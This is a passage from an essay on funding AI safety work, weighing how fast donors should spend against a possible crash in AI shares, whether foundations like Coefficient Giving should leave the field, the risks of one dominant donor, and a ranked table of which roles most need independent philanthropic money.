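The more lasting harm from having few grantmakers may be that they never look at some subjects. According to a comment on *three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, new grantmakers take responsibility for whole new areas. One had funded dozens of projects in theory and interpretability, many by researchers who would not otherwise have worked on AI safety.

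### How fast to spend

Chen wrote his questions about AI safety grants for a strategy meeting in October 2026 and published them in November with comments from about five people. The first, about the danger of a crash in AI shares, also affects how fast donors should give. Suppose that the chance of an 80 percent fall is 10 percent and that prices otherwise stay the same. Waiting then costs a donor 8 percent of the money on average:

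0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08

If the risk of a crash were the only reason to hurry, rushing a grant would be worthwhile only if it did more than 92 percent as much good as a careful one. With a 25 percent chance of a crash, that threshold would fall to 80 percent. Donors could also protect themselves without rushing by selling some of their shares and keeping the money. However, one commenter had heard from Anthropic employees that a slowdown in AI would bring down the whole economy, in which case selling shares may protect donors less.

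Chen's commenters also asked what AI safety groups would need to work on after a crash. One thought that self-improving AI would then probably be much further away, and asked whether Chinese developers would stall too. Chen thought they probably would. In that case, a donor who had spent everything early would have prepared for an emergency that did not come, and would have no money left for slower work. A donor who expects transformative AI within a few years would accept that risk.

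### The case for leaving

Foundations have often left a field once others could pay for it, as Sloan left biomedical research. AI companies could afford to fund much more safety research, and a foundation that spends money on AI safety has less to spend on malaria. Foundations might also be paying for research that the companies ought to fund themselves.

Other funders could take over some of the work fairly soon. Companies could pay for safety research that improves their products and for much of the training of the people they hire. Governments and chipmakers could supply most of the computing. A fee on AI companies could pay for routine tests of new models, if a public body collected the money and chose the evaluators. In each case, a philanthropic funder could announce the conditions under which it would stop funding the work, such as when a fee system had operated for two years.

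Leaving the whole field now would be much riskier. The Whitaker Foundation had a new federal institute to take over its work, but the public bodies that test AI models are too small to do the same for Coefficient Giving. Public money can also disappear or come with political conditions, as American scientists found in 2025. There is little sign so far that philanthropy has kept companies from paying, since Anthropic made its billion-dollar plan with Accenture while foundation money for AI safety was growing quickly.

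Groups that judge the companies would lose the most. Anthropic already controls what METR can see and how much of the evidence it can publish. If METR also needed Anthropic's money to pay its staff, it would have to consider whether each harsh finding might leave it unable to pay them, even if Anthropic never made a threat. A group with its own money can refuse bad terms, publish its reasons and look for other work.

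### One donor's influence

If Coefficient Giving stays, the field may come to depend on it too much. 80,000 Hours estimates that philanthropists had given less than $5 billion in total to AI safety by mid-2026. Coefficient Giving's expected commitments for 2026 alone are equal to more than a fifth of that total. If it left suddenly, its grantees would be in much the same position as the nuclear security groups that MacArthur stopped funding.

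A dominant donor can narrow a field without meaning to. Researchers learn what it likes and write their proposals accordingly, as Raymond Fosdick feared in the 1930s that scientists would. They may also hesitate to criticize it, since it has funded many of their colleagues and possible employers. If its grantmakers wrongly reject an idea, researchers may not find anyone else to fund it.

Several newer arrangements give applicants more choice. Small funders with their own views, such as the grantmaker who looks for work on superintelligence, may accept proposals that a larger organization rejected. Regranting, in which a donor gives several people budgets to spend as they judge best, produced the early grants to Neuronpedia and Long. Lightcone Commons lets donors share the cost of projects and use the same evaluators, while each donor decides what to fund.

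However, counting donors can exaggerate their variety. Muehlhauser says that his organization advises dozens of other AI safety funders, so several donors may rely on one team's opinion. Donors who share evaluators on a platform could miss the same things. FAR.AI argues that having several funders protects its independence, and having several does make it easier to survive losing one. But one of its main funders is an AI safety fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. Variety helps most when funders have different interests and decide separately.

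### Ranking the roles

Where philanthropic money matters most depends partly on whether anyone else would pay for the work, and on whether the work needs to be independent of those who would. The ranking below is the author's inference from the evidence above, and no source proposes it.

| Rank | Role | Would anyone else pay? | Does it need independence from them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evaluation and criticism | Companies and governments for tests, hardly anyone for criticism | Yes, very much |
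| 2 | Advocacy | Companies and individual donors, for causes they favor | Yes |
| 3 | New organizations | Rarely before they exist | Depends on the problem |
| 4 | Research with no commercial use | Governments, to some extent | Somewhat |
| 5 | Training | Companies and universities, in part | Little, except for future critics |
| 6 | Tools, data and computing | Companies and governments, for most computing | Little, except for tests of a supplier's models |

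Evaluation comes first, even though companies are willing to spend heavily on it, because their funding makes the results hard to trust. Advocacy meets both tests less clearly, since rich individuals can pay for it and some have interests of their own. Third and fourth place are close. A government can fund theory, as Britain does, but it is less likely to pay someone to spend a few weeks working out whether a new organization should exist.

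The highest-ranked roles are not necessarily the ones that can use the most money. Critics and evaluators need lawyers, analysts and some computing, but probably not a billion dollars a year, and too much money could attract people with little to contribute. Training and theory may be able to use more, even though other funders could share the cost. The order would change if governments set up a reliable fee system for evaluation. Foundations could then leave most routine testing to that system and keep paying for people who criticize both the companies and the public evaluators.
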